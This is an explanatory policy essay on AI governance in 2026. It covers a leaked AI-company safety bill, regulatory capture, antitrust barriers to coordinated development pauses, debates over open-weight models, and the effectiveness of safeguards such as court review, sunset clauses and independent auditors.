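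In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the June order should have made its framework mandatory. A mandatory law with published criteria could leave officials less discretion than a voluntary scheme with secret ones, even though it sounds like more government power. Congress would have to pass such a law. According to an analysis in Just Security, courts would quickly stop a licensing scheme with no basis in statute.

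Regulatory capture may still come later. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score attacks on a model's safeguards. Anthropic hopes this will become the basis of rules for the whole industry. If it does, four established companies would have designed a test that every later developer has to pass.

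### A bill written by an AI company

The testing law that Amodei proposed in his June essay included protection against political favouritism. A public agency would do the testing, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects would.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

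Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, had argued a month earlier that large companies don't need to capture a regulator if they write the regulations themselves. The leaked bill partly supports him, since its requirements for evaluators were weaker than those in Amodei's essay. But the court requirement could have been a check on the government as well as a favour to the industry, because it would have protected any developer, large or small, from a repeat of what happened in June.

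The safety advocates' complaint is also the opposite of Andreessen's. He fears rules so heavy that only large companies can comply. A weak rule costs little to comply with and keeps out few start-ups, so if this bill was an attempt at capture, it would have been meant to spare the leading developers from restraint.

### Permission to slow down together

By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international system that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no company would slow down alone because its rivals would overtake it. In September Amodei asked for antitrust permission for competitors to coordinate a slower pace.

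Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why AI labs might need legal protection to pause together. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits and harms, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause could count as such an agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that loses such a case can owe its victims three times their losses.

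Developers run little legal risk by pausing on their own and the most by formally agreeing to pause together. The risk would fall in between if each developer signed a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test models and trigger pauses. Felstead points out that a court would treat the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, as proof of an illegal agreement.

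Courts have good reason to be suspicious, because a pause can be profitable even if nobody believes in the danger. Suppose four developers each earn $6 billion a year after running costs and spend $5 billion of that on new models, leaving a profit of $1 billion. If all four stop development for six months while customers keep paying for the existing models, each saves $2.5 billion and its profit for the year rises to $3.5 billion.

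A pause that binds only the leading AI companies would disperse capability. If open-weight developers are six months behind and keep working, they would catch up during a six-month pause. The leaders would therefore want the pause to cover everyone, which would freeze each company's place in the ranking.

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson gave his personal view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes similar hostility in the wider administration. Some senators, however, tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Hanley and Rao called the companies' request "a ruse"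 and proposed a structure for safety talks instead (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Washington Monthly).

The best case for collaboration comes from Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission who now works at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) argues that legal uncertainty deters projects that would have created useful products and standards. He wants regulators to promise that they will ordinarily leave certain projects alone, including joint research, shared sites and power for data centres, common safety tests, and standards that let customers move their data. Smaller developers could gain the most from sharing equipment they can't afford alone.

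But Abbott excludes bare agreements on price or output from this protection. His argument covers a shared test for dangerous capabilities, but probably not an agreement to stop building models.

Felstead also wants any antitrust relief to be narrow. In an earlier Lawfare article, he suggested copying the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. For a pause, he thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at set capability levels, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

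Such a law would replace the risk of a cartel with the risk of a government that decides who must stop. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that rules based on officials' judgement of risk could reward safer methods, but would be easier for a malicious or incompetent government to misuse. A fixed limit on computing power is cruder but leaves officials less to decide.

### Open-weight models, the hardest case

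Open-weight models put pressure on closed developers' prices, and no official has to decide who gets access to them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands concentrates power in the few companies that governments trust with it. It also creates single points of failure, since many users depend on the same few models. They doubt that such limits would last, because training gets cheaper and enforcement would have to become more intrusive every year. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks happen. For example, a filter at the receiving end can often detect a fraudulent email that the model writing it could not.

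The security case for limits starts with the fact that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. If one user in ten million wants to cause mass harm, a model with 100 million users has ten such people. The developer of a closed model can watch for them and cut them off, but the developer of an open model can't do either.

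The case for restricting open models depends on the kind of attack they could enable. If closed models find software flaws six months before open models can, defenders have six months to fix them. There may be no comparable fix for a new biological virus. This difference supports limits on open models that tests show would seriously help someone make biological weapons, but it gives much less reason to restrict all capable open models.

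American politicians worry especially about the widely used open-weight models from China. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on how American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, use these models. The chairs call this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

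Those recommendations would do little to concentrate power if American open models arrived soon enough. Most companies could keep using the Chinese models in the meantime. But a complete ban without a replacement would remove much of the price competition that closed developers face.

Both sides have commercial interests. The AI Daily Brief reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led an industry letter in July defending open-source AI, which OpenAI signed after a short delay and Anthropic did not. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Anthropic sells access to closed models.

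Limits would also be hard to write into law. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight AI. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but not on weights a developer has already published. It is unclear whether the Constitution protects model weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide.

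### How well safeguards on regulators work

Size thresholds are the simplest protection for small firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves some duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The $20 million rule would cost a company of that size 4% of its revenue, compared with 20% for a company with $100 million. Thresholds do spare small firms, but the French evidence shows that some firms stay small to keep the exemption. Thresholds also don't prevent regulatory capture or stop the state from becoming too powerful.

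Amodei's proposal would give the government a narrow mandate to block models only over four specified dangers, so it could not block one for its politics. But the June order had a narrow mandate too, and the government used another law instead. The Center for American Progress therefore wants mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override to apply no matter which power an administration uses. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the security tests secret but publishing the computing or capability level that triggers a review, so that developers would at least know whether the rules applied to them.

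Court review helps only if it is fast. If a withdrawn model earned $50 million a day, an 18-day ban would cost its developer $900 million and a one-year lawsuit more than $18 billion, so most companies would make a deal with the government instead. Courts can move quickly, as they did in June 1971, when the government won an order stopping The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper 15 days later. But the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 for the right to publish encryption software and waited four years for an appeals court to rule in his favour. Court review is especially weak for export controls, because a 2018 law exempts most decisions about them from the usual review of government agencies. A law could make any ban on a model lapse after two weeks unless a judge extends it.

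Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, have a mixed record. The Civil Aeronautics Board closed on the schedule Congress set. But 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire after four years, and Congress made 14 of them permanent. Legislators have to vote to keep an expiring rule, and the people who benefit from it will lobby them to renew it.

Competing private evaluators could make it harder for a company or a government to control the results through a single agency. But they could also compete for business by judging developers leniently. Economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report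 falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment is good evidence that who chooses and pays the evaluator matters at least as much as the number of evaluators. AI may be harder to audit than a chimney because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Only a few organisations can test frontier models well, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a leading lab has a reason to be lenient even if a common fund pays for the evaluation.
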